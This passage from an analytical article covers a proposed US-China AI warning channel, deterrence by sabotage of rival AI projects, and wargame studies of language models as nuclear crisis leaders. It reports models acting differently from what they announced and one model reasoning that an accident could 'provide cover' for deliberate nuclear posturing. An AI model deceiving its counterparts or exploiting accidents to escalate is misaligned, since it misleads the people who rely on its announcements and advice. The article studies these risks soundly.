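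EconoTimes notes that public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning. Triolo thought it would need some dedicated technical staff. He also pointed out that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government. Without such rules, Washington could not warn Beijing about something that only an American developer knew. If the portal had been Chinese, an immediate message between the two governments could have saved at most 40 of the 84 days.

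The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead the talks. Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other, and that he also expected to discuss how to test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. China's summary did not mention testing. Both men are mainly responsible for economic relations, so they have their leaders' attention, but this also ties the channel to the dispute over trade and chips. Days before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures.

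China has cut off contact during disputes before. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and that contacts remained limited even after the two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it. A working group of defence officials on crisis communication first met on 2 and 3 November 2026. That group may matter more than the AI channel if an intrusion reaches military systems, because its members belong to the organisations that would decide whether to respond.

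Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China would allow. In his view, China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. A channel for warnings requires less than most kinds of cooperation, though, because neither side has to slow down or share its technology. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 while their arms race continued.

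The two governments then set the next exchange for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News. That article describes only preparations and does not show that the exchange took place. The Shenzhen summit produced a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but no details about the channel.

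### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers would rely on threats as well as warnings. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI. If one state began a project that might let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. The three writers called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that it already described the position of the leading AI powers, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

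The proposal addresses the commitment problem that Powell traces to rapid shifts in power. If both sides expect sabotage, neither should try for an overwhelming lead.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), explains why the fear of a sudden shift could be dangerous even if the shift never came. AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise, so two governments could each believe they were ahead. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised its systems. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, though Fearon has argued that countermeasures would defeat such efforts. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to act in a crisis.

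Under the threat of sabotage, a state could also mistake an accident for an attack. Large computer systems often fail without sabotage. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI project has a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure in a month without sabotage, and a 50 per cent chance in a month when a rival attempts it. If the chance of an attempt in any month is 1 per cent, a failure raises the probability that there was one to only about 5 per cent, and engineers should look for a fault of their own. If both governments have adopted sabotage as a policy and the chance is 20 per cent, the same failure makes an attempt more likely than not, at about 56 per cent.

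A state that wants to deter its rivals by threatening sabotage must convince them that it can and would carry it out. As they become more convinced, every breakdown looks more suspicious to them. Runaway agents make this worse, since an agent that entered a rival's data centre by mistake would look much like the first stage of an attack. Christopher LaRoche, in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that EconoTimes summarises, warns that the United States and China have no shared criteria for reporting an incident and no common understanding of how to respond, so either could misread a technical event as an attack.

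*Superintelligence Strategy* partly addresses this danger by recommending that states tell each other clearly which steps would follow which provocations, build data centres far from cities, and allow some transparency into what happens inside them. Remote data centres would reduce deaths in an attack. Transparency could help more with accidents, since records might show that a failure began with a broken component. But the same records could reveal how a project works and where it is vulnerable, so a developer that feared sabotage would be reluctant to share them. Stating the steps in advance would limit the damage from a mistake only if the first step were mild enough to reverse, such as a demand for an explanation.

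### AI models as crisis advisers

Leaders who have to interpret a suspicious failure in a few hours may ask an AI model for advice. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a narrower phrase that would leave many smaller actions to machines. Aehrenthal and Izvolsky also relied on an unrecorded understanding in 1908 and soon disagreed about what it meant.

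Even the broader version would let a model recommend an attack, as long as a person approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how three models behave when they play the leaders themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose developers have since released more capable models, played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.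 The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the researcher's scores for them, which went up to 1,000.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias in predicting the opponent | 43 points too peaceful | 6 points too aggressive | 55 points too aggressive |
| Average error when it expected too little aggression | 135 points | 172 points | 179 points |
| How often its action matched its announcement | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |

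GPT-5.2 tended to predict too much restraint and Gemini too little, while Claude's errors nearly cancelled out. The second row shows the size of one kind of error, not its frequency, so Claude could be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in some cases. In one game, Claude was close to victory and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

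At low levels of escalation Claude usually did what it had announced, but at higher levels it went further than its announcement in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 put this down to poor judgement or a lack of control and did not consider that an opponent might exceed its announcements on purpose, a mistake Jervis would have recognised.

Payne also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. The change was visible only to that model. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and some models tried to exploit them. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Gemini deliberately chose one of the tournament's three full nuclear wars, and the other two happened because accidents pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the already extreme actions it had chosen.

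At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. Time pressure seemed to affect GPT-5.2 greatly. It lost every game against other models when there was no deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one. But only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

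The instructions may explain some of the aggression. Payne gave the leaders personalities, including one described as unpredictable, and in some scenarios told the models that an opportunity might not come again. The models were also trying to win a game, and nuclear war in it killed no real people. No humans played the same games, so the results cannot show that people would have done better.

Another experiment suggests that instructions can make a large difference. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days from a neutral start. They ran the game ten times for each setting and scored every action, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

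| Change to the model | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Asked to weigh its aims against the risk of a bad response | 4.61 | 28% |
| Much less randomness in its answers | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asked to think about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent. Asking the models to think about de-escalation lowered it more, and nuclear actions disappeared from those games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

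Their results do not fully support that conclusion. The score measured only how far the countries escalated, not whether they achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have done very well. In Payne's open-ended games, opponents learned they could safely press GPT-5.2 because it kept showing restraint. Rivals may be able to exploit a prompt that calms an adviser, as they can a strategy that forgives too many defections, especially if they know about the prompt. An official who wanted a justification for force could also ask for a more aggressive answer. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that other models might respond differently.

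In both experiments the models made the decisions, while in a real crisis they would probably advise people who could ignore them. Officials might follow a recommendation because they were short of time, or quote it to support what they already wanted, as McNamara used the mistranslated intercept in 1964. Simulations between models cannot measure either effect. Researchers would have to give experienced officials the same simulated crisis with and without a model's advice, though the officials would still know that no lives were at risk.
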